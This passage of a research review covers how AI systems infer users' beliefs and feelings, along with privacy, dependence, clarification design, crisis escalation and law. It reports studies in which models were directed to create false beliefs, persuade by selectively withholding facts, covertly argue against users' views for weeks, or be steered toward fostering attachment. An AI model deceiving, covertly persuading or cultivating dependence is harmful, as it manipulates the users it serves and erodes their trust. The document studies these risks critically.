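| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |

These figures cover the 440 false-belief tasks. Forty people who tried the tasks with a click-and-drag interface scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

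The four best models were about equally good at working out what people believed, but GPT-5 was much better at creating those beliefs. Accurate inference therefore isn't enough to mislead people. That also takes planning, which developers are improving for other reasons. The two Haiku models rarely managed to infer beliefs or create them, which suggests that some accuracy is necessary, although GPT-5 completed 74 tasks for which it failed the matching questions.

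The simulated people went wherever the model sent them and never became suspicious, which makes the tasks much easier than deceiving a real person. The researchers also told the models which beliefs to produce, so the results show what the models can do, not whether they would choose to mislead anyone. All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

### Does knowing a person's mind help to change it?

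*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game about three policy proposals. One player, the persuader, knows all nine facts about the proposals' effects and wants the other player, the target, to choose a particular proposal. The target doesn't know four of the facts. Learning a particular two of them would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead the target to choose a different one, so the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others. In half of the conditions, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the rest it has to ask or guess.

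The table shows how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

| Target | o3, had to ask or guess | o3, told | People, had to ask or guess | People, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role with set values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the bot knew and wanted, it did no better than chance. Yet in the same condition it persuaded people about half the time, while asking them almost nothing. With people who had their own values, it asked an average of 0.6 questions and disclosed 5.1 facts per game. A model can evidently persuade people without understanding them well, perhaps because people volunteer information or respond to a large number of arguments.

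But accurate information about the target may still make a model more persuasive. When o3 was given this information, its success rate in persuading people who had their own values rose from 43% to 94%. That comparison includes only 41 games, and the difference was not significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. If the difference is real, a model that could infer the same information for itself would gain the same advantage.

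Larger studies have found that tailoring adds little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases demographic details. Tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point whichever method was used. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than a basic instruction to be persuasive. Training a model to persuade could also add more than tailoring did. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

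Other results are more favourable to tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT had significantly more influence than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Tailored messages raised more than generic ones in one study, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. This suggests that misreading partly protects people from persuasion, and that a more accurate system would remove that protection.

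*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports the most realistic test, a field experiment in which participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. Some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. This shows that a chatbot can know a person's opinion and argue against it in secret for weeks with little effect. But the chatbots needed to know only that opinion, so the experiment doesn't show what detailed knowledge of someone's fears and hopes would add.

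### What accurate inference exposes

An inference can harm a user's privacy because it is accurate. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. A model can use her request to infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, none of which she stated.

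In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) measured how much personal information one conversation reveals. Claude, instructed to treat personal information as private by default, played 240 people with profiles from an American health survey and talked to GPT-5.4 about their troubles. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and use of counselling. It found evidence for nine of them on average, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so it correctly inferred about a third of each profile. In the worst case, it inferred that the person was a 43-year-old female medical practitioner who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had stopped seeing a counsellor.

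Short conversations and mildly distressed users were exposed too. But the simulated users revealed different things from real clients. The severity of their depression was apparent in 86% of simulated conversations, compared with 27% of real counselling transcripts. Their sex was apparent in 25% of simulated conversations and 86% of real transcripts. The study therefore probably overestimates how much people reveal about their mental health and underestimates how much they reveal about other things.

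For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves and had a Llama model infer the users' demographics from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Most of the evidence for country and gender was in the first 5% of a person's history.

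The model's errors followed stereotypes, as it tended to classify users who wrote about technical subjects as men and users who wrote fluent English as American. It misclassified half of the women as men, misidentified the country of about half of the Pakistani users, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A more accurate model would not misclassify a female programmer as a man, but it would create a different harm by revealing her gender to anyone who had the supposedly anonymous logs.

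Users object to accurate inferences as well as wrong ones. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. The users were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was right and they wanted it hidden. They were generally comfortable with the company that runs the chatbot using such inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so. Eighteen people can't represent all users, but their answers suggest that whether people accept an inference can depend on which company uses it. This matters in practice because OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on what users discuss.

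### Does feeling understood make people dependent?

A user who feels understood may trust a chatbot more than its reliability justifies. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the main long trial, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, and reported it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

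These are the estimated differences at the end, after adjusting for starting scores and time spent chatting. Positive numbers mean more loneliness, dependence or compulsive use.

| Comparison | Loneliness (scale of 1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
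| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

All of these effects are small, and most are the opposite of what one might fear. Neither the more expressive voice nor the more intimate topics increased dependence on average. The amount of use was a stronger warning sign. People who chatted for longer each day became lonelier (a regression coefficient of 0.03), saw less of other people (−0.05) and depended more on the chatbot (0.10). But nobody assigned them to chat for longer, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

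The evidence on trust is weaker still. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it (0.13), but the researchers measured trust only at the end, when dependence could already have raised it. Participants who thought the chatbot recognised and cared about their negative emotions socialised slightly more with other people (0.05), while those who thought it shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it (0.04). Feeling understood may therefore be less of a problem than believing that the chatbot has feelings.

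*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a separate trial by researchers at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another kept information from earlier sessions, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, but personalisation did not increase this effect. It also did not make them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

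Users also rated the chatbot as more competent each day, even the version that forgot everything between sessions. Its competence can't have grown much, so this is some evidence that trust can rise without better performance, although people may also have learned to use it better. Familiarity seems to have raised the ratings more than being understood did. Still, the version with a memory drew out personal details at a faster rate as the days went on, and users of that version and the one that knew nothing became less comfortable asking other people for advice.

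A chatbot's manner may matter more for safety than how accurately it infers what users think and feel. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Users became most attached at a moderate setting, and the strongest setting put them off. A company that wanted attached users could look for that moderate setting without improving the model's inferences.

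None of these trials varied how accurately the chatbot inferred what users felt, so they can't rule out that accuracy contributes to dependence. Their results do make it less likely that accuracy is the main cause.

### Accuracy, aims and control

Suppose a chatbot infers that a man who logs on every night is lonely. If he just works nights, better inference would correct the mistake. If he really is lonely, the effect on him depends on how the inference is used. A chatbot designed for his well-being might encourage him to ring his sister. One designed to maximise use might ask him another personal question just as he is about to leave. If the company sells the inference to an advertiser, he may start to see offers for a paid companion app. The inference is equally accurate in all three cases, and improving it would make each use more effective.

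People can also use theory of mind to help or to harm. Street cites research in which children who led groups of bullies were better at it than their followers and their victims. In simulated negotiations, agents that could reason through more layers of belief ("I think that you think...") got better results, up to five layers. An assistant with this ability would help the person it negotiates for and put the other side at a disadvantage.

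A system shouldn't always help users get what they want either, because some want to hurt themselves or someone else. In these cases, it should use an accurate inference to prevent the harm.

Street adds that thoughts and feelings are temporary. A system could correctly infer that someone hates their job, store this, and still act on it a month later, after they have changed their mind. The stored inference would then be a misreading, and the user could correct it only if they knew it existed.

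## How can designers limit the harm of a wrong inference?

Designers can have a system ask before it acts on an uncertain inference, show users what it has inferred about them, and respond to danger in steps that end with bringing in a person. There is some evidence for all three, but most of it comes from volunteers, ordinary chatbot users and simulated patients, and hardly any from real patients or disabled people. A fourth idea, encouraging distressed users to interpret a chatbot's replies for themselves, is still only a proposal.

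### Ask before assuming

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant, "I can't face Thursday", and it infers that she wants to cancel that day's therapy appointment. Checking with her first would take a few seconds, whereas cancelling by mistake would lose her a slot she may have waited weeks for.

Let p be the probability that the inference is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong inference and c the cost of asking. Acting at once costs (1 − p) × L on average. Asking costs c, assuming that she answers truthfully. The assistant should therefore act without asking only if:

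(1 − p) × L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L

If a wrong cancellation is ten times as bad as asking a question, the assistant should cancel without asking only when it is more than 90% confident that the user wants to cancel. At 85% confidence, the expected harm of cancelling is 1.5 times that of asking, so it should ask. At 95%, the expected harm is only half that of asking, so it can cancel. If an error is a thousand times as bad as a question, the threshold is 99.9%, and the assistant should almost always ask.

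An assistant also needs to ask fewer questions if its errors are easier to correct. If the assistant announced the cancellation and waited an hour before sending it, she could stop it with one word.

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people roughly followed this rule. In the first, 125 people responded to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the menu was long, they were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they didn't know the customer's tastes. They were more likely to list everything when the menu was short. A chatbot can also answer without asking first if one reply covers all the likely meanings.

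In the second experiment, people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. A mistake could be trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Making the instruction unclear raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but making the possible mistake more serious raised it by only about 4.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes a similar calculation. A language model lists what the user might mean and scores how well each possibility fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in answering. This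 rules out questions that would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help with the task, such as what time someone wants breakfast when the task is to choose the milk.

The researchers tested the assistant on cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given other users' preferences as examples, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as the assistant. In a separate question-answering task, the assistant asked less when users could easily correct it afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to think. All the users were simulated, so the study can't show how many questions a real person would tolerate.

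### When the rule fails

The rule depends on an accurate value for p. Suppose the assistant is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. It will cancel the appointment without asking, and the average harm will equal that of asking the user three questions, not the half question it calculated.

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received three facts about a person and did tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims made about the person had no adequate support in the facts. Unsupported claims can still be true, and asking a model to describe an unseen apartment encourages guessing. But some models also failed to notice their own unsupported claims. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while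 an independent model classed 48.7% of them that way.

Within a single model, these self-checks were moderately good at separating weaker claims from stronger ones. A designer could therefore use the self-checks to decide which inferences to verify first, but would need outside evidence to set the threshold for acting on an inference.

The rule also assumes that the user's answer is conclusive. In the earlier example of a user who says "I'm fine", a curt refusal to say more raised the probability of hidden distress to 25%. Suppose the chatbot then asks directly whether the user is distressed. If 60% of users who are hiding distress deny it, and everyone who is fine also says no, a denial lowers the probability only to about 17% (0.15 / 0.90). The chatbot should accept the answer politely but keep watching for signs of distress.

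*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which people who used chatbots for mental health support said they disguised details because they feared for their privacy. If the company promised confidentiality and kept that promise, users might give more accurate answers.

Finally, c rises as users tire, because a tenth question is more annoying than a first. Any question that needs a typed answer also takes a lot of effort for someone who types with their eyes. The scoring guide by Belli and colleagues rates a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts as best practice but marks down safety questions that are repetitive, unnecessary or rigid. A speech aid could offer "yes" and "no" buttons, although a user whose answer is neither would still have to type it.

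### Show users what the system has inferred

If users can see an inference, they can correct it before it does harm. In an early test, Chen, Wu and colleagues added a dashboard to a Llama 2 chatbot (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). They trained simple classifiers to read the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its internal activity. The dashboard showed each estimate with a confidence percentage, and users could override an estimate and get a new answer.

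Nineteen people used the chatbot to choose an outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education matched, on average, what 78% of users said about themselves. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

By using the controls, participants could see how much the estimates affected the answers. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three users got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates, but some found seeing them uncomfortable, particularly when an estimate was wrong. The participants were mostly students and researchers, and the dashboard showed demographic traits, so someone in distress might react very differently to a display reading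 "depressed: 72%".

Some later displays show the chatbot's character instead of the user's. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes one that tracks traits such as how romantic the model is becoming. A user could see this trait rise after writing that they had been feeling lonely. Seeing a problem doesn't necessarily lead people to fix it. In an earlier study, *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who saw the traits of a chatbot they had designed revised its instructions about as often as people who did not (1.64 versions on average, compared with 1.58).

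Monteiro and colleagues used the closest successor to the 2024 dashboard to show 18 people what a model could infer from their ChatGPT histories. The tool gives each inference a confidence score and links it to the supporting messages. Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate. About 10% were inaccurate and uncomfortable. For example, the tool treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and treated a single request as a habit. Another 7% were accurate but uncomfortable. Participants wanted to correct the wrong inferences and restrict who could use some of the right ones, so a "delete" button alone would not meet both needs.

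Checking every inference would be a lot of work for users. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, most models added roughly 5 to 15 inferred attributes per round of conversation, which would leave a user with 40 to 120 to review after eight rounds. Users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted a way to correct a chatbot's memory, and information the model had inferred was perhaps the hardest kind to manage. Designers could reduce this work by showing users only the inferences that are about to affect a reply.

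Disclosure can also spoil an experience users value. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat with a companion called Day for a month, then showed them its profiles of them and its hidden goals for the conversations. Some participants felt empowered, but others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues recommend making such information available on demand. Users who don't want to see it can then avoid it, but an error in a profile will remain if nobody looks.

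### Help users to interpret the reply

A chatbot that misjudges someone may do them no harm if they treat its reply as one possible interpretation. Pendse and colleagues call their version of this idea reflective interpretability. It means that users can understand how the chatbot produced a reply, know what kinds of support it can't give, and get help reflecting on the reply in a way that serves their long-term well-being.

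The reasoning comes from clinical research on people in distress, who are more likely to see neutral information as negative or about themselves and to jump to conclusions. They may also accept new information as fact and act on it, especially if it seems to come from an authority. People can easily see a chatbot as an authority on personal matters, such as their marriage, after it has helped them with practical tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet. Many therapists avoid this problem by treating the client as the expert on their own experience.

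Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "You avoid your friends because you fear rejection." A more reflective reply would call this one possibility, mention what the user said that suggested it, and ask what else might explain the avoidance. If the user is just exhausted, the question gives them a chance to say so.

Pendse and colleagues propose four designs based on existing practice in mental health care:

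- When a conversation turns to mental health, the chatbot explains what it can and can't do and asks what kind of support the user wants. Therapists call this role induction.
- While well, the user records their warning signs, the people they trust and what they want to happen in a crisis. This is an advance directive.
- The chatbot regularly asks which approaches are helping and adjusts them, as a psychiatrist adjusts a dose. It could also show how a different style of therapy would have handled the conversation.
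- A user who has had a distressing conversation can report it to a team that investigates and explains what went wrong.

The first of these would also make refusals less of a shock, because users would know the limits in advance. But every extra step takes effort, and many people turn to chatbots because they are easy to use. Showing users a model's full reasoning could also make them feel pathologised or manipulated.

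A more basic problem, as Pendse and colleagues point out, is that distress makes it harder to process and reflect on new information. The people who most need to question a reply may therefore be the least able to. Someone with a delusion might also use the invitation to question a reply to find further hidden meanings in it. The advance directive partly avoids the problem because the user does the thinking beforehand. Pendse and colleagues did not test any of the designs on patients, and they recommend measuring whether such features increase users' sense of agency without discouraging them from seeking support.

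### Match the response to the risk

The ask-or-act rule sets a different threshold for each response, so a chatbot can ask a gentle question at the first sign of danger and take stronger measures as the evidence grows.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system from the company Sword Health that works in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads each message along with the earlier conversation and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others.
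2. If it flags a danger, a reasoning model checks whether the user might be speaking figuratively or describing the past.
3. If the danger seems real, the system gives the chatbot instructions for its reply, taken from clinical guidelines.

Five psychologists judged 662 conversations with simulated patients, without knowing that only some of the chatbots had this system. They looked for a clear, proportionate response with suitable questions and crisis resources. With the system, the estimated probability of such a response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. The improvement for GPT-5-chat could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points.

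The system detected 92% of the conversations that the psychologists considered risky, but only 57% of the individual risky messages. In about a fifth of the risky conversations, it flagged the danger at least two turns later than the psychologists did. Part of this delay is a matter of judgement, because the psychologists often disagreed about when the danger began, but a user might still leave before the system flags it.

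It also flagged 15% of the safe conversations. At that rate, on a general chatbot where 0.15% of users were planning suicide, only about 1% of its flags would be right. The real figure would probably be higher, because the safe conversations in the test were based on mental health posts and were harder to judge than ordinary chat.

### Who answers, and how quickly?

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a form of handover already in use. An adult user nominates a friend, relative or carer, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the notification, which mentions self-harm but includes no transcript. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. The announcement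 reports no results, so the feature's effect on users in danger is unknown.

People in immediate danger may need help in less than an hour. In the United States they can contact the 988 lifeline, where trained counsellors answer calls, texts and online chats. The Government Accountability Office's report *Suicide Prevention* (2026) covers the lifeline's performance from July 2022 to September 2025.

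| Contact | Share answered | Average wait in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Rose from about 83% to 90% | 31 to 39 seconds |
| Texts | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes |
| Chats | 70% to 99%, depending on the month | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

Some of the unanswered contacts came from people who changed their minds. The national figures also average out large differences between states, where the share of calls answered in September 2025 ranged from about 57% to 100%. Someone who has been typing to a chatbot may well prefer texting, which has had the longest waits. The chatbot could tell them that calling is usually faster and stay in the conversation until a counsellor replies.

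False alarms can lengthen the wait for everyone who contacts the 988 lifeline, which received about 157,000 contacts a week in September 2025. In the earlier example, a detector on a service the size of ChatGPT flagged about 9 million people a week. If 1% of them contacted 988, its workload would rise by more than half.

People at greatest risk may be the least willing to have a chatbot involve someone else. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had sought emotional support from AI. Most already had professional care, and the most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. The more severe their condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. Someone who feels like a burden may never nominate a trusted contact. The survey can't show whether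 these people would have been grateful for help afterwards, but it suggests that a chatbot should explain why it is involving someone else and offer a choice of whom to contact.

### When the user misreads the system

A wrong inference can start with a user's mistaken belief about what the chatbot remembers. Suppose a man writes, "It happened again with Dad." He assumes that the chatbot remembers last month's conversation about his father's falls. It doesn't, so it guesses that he and his father argued and suggests an apology. More accurate inference about the father would help only a little, because the man hasn't mentioned the falls.

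In mutual theory of mind, each side has a picture of the other's mind and revises it in response to feedback. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) credits this definition to Wang and Goel. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) says the user should understand what the system knows about them, and the system should represent what the user believes about it. The chatbot in the example would then infer that the man expects it to remember, tell him that it doesn't, and ask what happened.

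*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent with a separate layer for repairing misunderstandings. When a user objects, this layer looks for the mistaken interpretation, revises it and explains the change step by step. The explanation lets the user notice if the agent has replaced one mistake with another.

Researchers disagree about how much a system needs to infer about its user. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues for AI that models its user and helps the user build an accurate model of the AI. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that good collaboration doesn't require the AI to have a theory of mind. It cites *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), in which people and an AI agent worked on a shared task in real time, and concludes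 that what mattered was how well the people understood the agent.

If that is right, a plain notice that the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations might prevent more misreadings than a better model of the user would. But partners in a shared task can see what the other is doing, whereas a chatbot has to infer grief or fear. None of this work tested mutual theory of mind with patients or disabled users.

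### Check the inferences against the person, over time

Designers can measure how often a system misreads people by recording its inferences and later asking users what they meant or felt. About nine in ten of the inferences made with 90% confidence should match the users' reports. These comparisons would supply the value of p for the ask-or-act rule. Designers should break down the results by group, because an average would have hidden the 12-point gap between men and women that Chen and colleagues found. Users would have to consent to the recording, and some would not tell researchers what they had kept from the chatbot.

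The tests also need to cover long conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* sorts simulated conversations by whether the chatbot's behaviour stays safe, worsens gradually, worsens early and stays bad, or worsens and then recovers. A test that scored only the first reply could miss these differences. Areias and colleagues found no decline in detection as conversations grew longer, but only 47 of the 400 they analysed had 19 or more turns, and some people talk to the same chatbot for months.

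Over such a period, a system also has to drop inferences that are no longer true. In the pilot by Sun and colleagues, the five models that accumulated inferences fastest removed at most 5% of them. However, the pilot covered only two fictional people, and the instructions told the models to preserve what they had stored. A researcher could test this with Street's example of someone who hates their job by having the user report a month later that a new manager has made it bearable, then checking whether the system still recommends resigning.

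## What does the law say about machines that infer mental states?

The law depends on who uses the machine and where. Illinois forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions, while California and other states require chatbot companies to recognise suicidal users. The European Union restricts systems that infer emotions from faces or voices, but its rules mostly don't cover inference from text. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

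### Whom the Illinois ban binds

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on 1 August 2025 and took effect immediately. Legislators passed it almost unanimously, at least partly in response to news stories about therapy chatbots that gave inaccurate or harmful advice, according to *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025).

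The Act forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public in Illinois, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also lists four things that a licensed professional may not allow AI to do:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions
2. communicate therapeutically with clients
3. produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved
4. "detect emotions or mental states"

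The fourth item, the ban on detection, applies to psychologists, social workers, counsellors and similar professionals, but not to the companies that make chatbots. It doesn't apply to psychiatrists either, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. Read literally, that definition would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators presumably didn't intend.

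The Act doesn't explain what counts as detecting a mental state. In psychology, mental states include beliefs and intentions, and any model that summarises a therapy session infers many of these. Yet the Act lets AI help prepare therapy notes, even from a recorded session if the client has agreed in writing. A therapist might wonder whether the program may note that a client seemed hopeless, or only that the client said they felt hopeless.

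A therapist may use an AI-drafted treatment plan after checking it, but the ban on detection has no exception for professional review. The therapist therefore apparently can't use the same program to flag that a client sounded suicidal last week, even as a prompt to reread the transcript.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy. Peer support means non-clinical help from people who have had mental health conditions or recovered from substance use. A peer-support group could therefore use an emotion detector that a psychologist could not.

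It is less clear whether the Act covers general chatbots. Its definition of therapy includes services that "improve" someone's mental health, which could describe nightly conversations with ChatGPT about depression. But a company could argue that its chatbot is a self-help resource and was never presented as a therapist.

The state can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. That is a large sum for a counsellor in private practice, but it would matter to a large company only if regulators counted each conversation as a separate violation. In that case, 1,000 conversations could lead to fines of up to $10 million.

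Illinois is now one of seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots, along with Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

### States that require detection

Laws on companion chatbots take almost the opposite approach. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists eleven states that had passed such laws by mid-2026. A central feature of these laws is the crisis intervention protocol, which sets out how to recognise when users express suicidal thoughts or show other signs of crisis and direct them to help such as the 988 lifeline.

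California's law was the first of the three West Coast laws to take effect, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes how Oregon and Washington built on it. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the duties that Oregon's law imposes, and BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* describes those that Washington's imposes. For New York, the table relies on a brief description in Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026).

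| State | What the company must do about users in crisis | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | Follow a suicide protocol, refer users to crisis services and report statistics | January 2026 |
| New York | Refer users to crisis services when the chatbot detects expressions of self-harm | Already in force |
| Oregon | Detect suicidal thoughts, interrupt the conversation with a referral and file annual reports | January 2027 |
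| Washington | Detect crises, give users information about help and report publicly each year | January 2027 |

Nebraska and Idaho have also passed safety and transparency laws for conversational AI, which take effect in July 2027.

If someone writes "There's no point any more" to a companion app in California, the company needs a procedure for recognising the danger. If she writes it to her psychologist in Illinois, who uses a program to scan clients' messages between sessions, the psychologist may be breaking the law by letting the program recognise the danger. The two laws don't strictly contradict each other, because they bind different people, but the Illinois rule keeps an automated warning from the person best placed to act on it. Colorado and Rhode Island appear on both Ruder's list and MultiState's.

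One argument for the Illinois approach is that a therapist who relies on software to detect despair may stop looking for it, and a program that misses it could give false comfort. A narrower rule could address this by letting therapists receive alerts but forbidding them to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a client is safe.

The crisis laws have a different weakness, which is that the required protocol may be inaccurate. MultiState's definition sets no limit on missed crises or false alarms. It also refers to what users express, so someone who only asks for help with a farewell letter may not trigger the protocol.

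Annual statistics may not reveal a detector's errors. A company that reports 10,000 referrals could have an accurate detector or one that often flags dark jokes. To interpret that number, regulators would also need clinicians to review a sample of conversations, including some the detector had not flagged.

The threat of lawsuits may lead companies to accept more false alarms. Intelligibberish reports that users in California can sue for $1,000 in statutory damages, and Oregon's law also lets individuals sue. A family is more likely to sue over a missed suicide plan than over an unwanted helpline number, so a cautious company will probably set a low threshold for showing the number.

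### The EU's rule depends on the body

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The definition does not include beliefs.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer can't use cameras to check whether call-centre staff are cheerful. Elsewhere emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk", which brings duties such as managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety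 checks under other EU laws, they begin in August 2028.

According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the workplace ban covers only systems that infer emotion from biometric data. This includes a system that infers emotion from how someone types, because typing rhythm is biometric, but not one that infers it from what they write. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the ban covers text as well, since the article that contains it doesn't mention biometric data.

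On the Commission's reading, an employer could use software to look for signs of frustration in the wording of a worker's emails without breaching this ban, although data protection and employment law might still prevent it. Using software to look for the same signs in the worker's voice would be illegal. This distinction is strange. Oded and colleagues found that words alone can reveal a great deal about how someone feels, so a worker has as much reason to object to the first system as to the second.

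The medical exception is narrow. Under the guidelines, it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work, or systems for detecting burnout or depression there. The guidelines would therefore rule out many of the uses of stress sensors that Curry and colleagues feared.

The Act still applies to some text-based systems. It also bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, whatever data the system uses. Selling a therapy chatbot as a medical device could also make it high-risk under the Act, even if it processes only text.

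### What the FDA's advisers said

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee considered only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. This left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which far more people use.

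The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression. The hypothetical patient is sometimes tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The committee thought such a device could bring help sooner to such patients, especially in rural areas.

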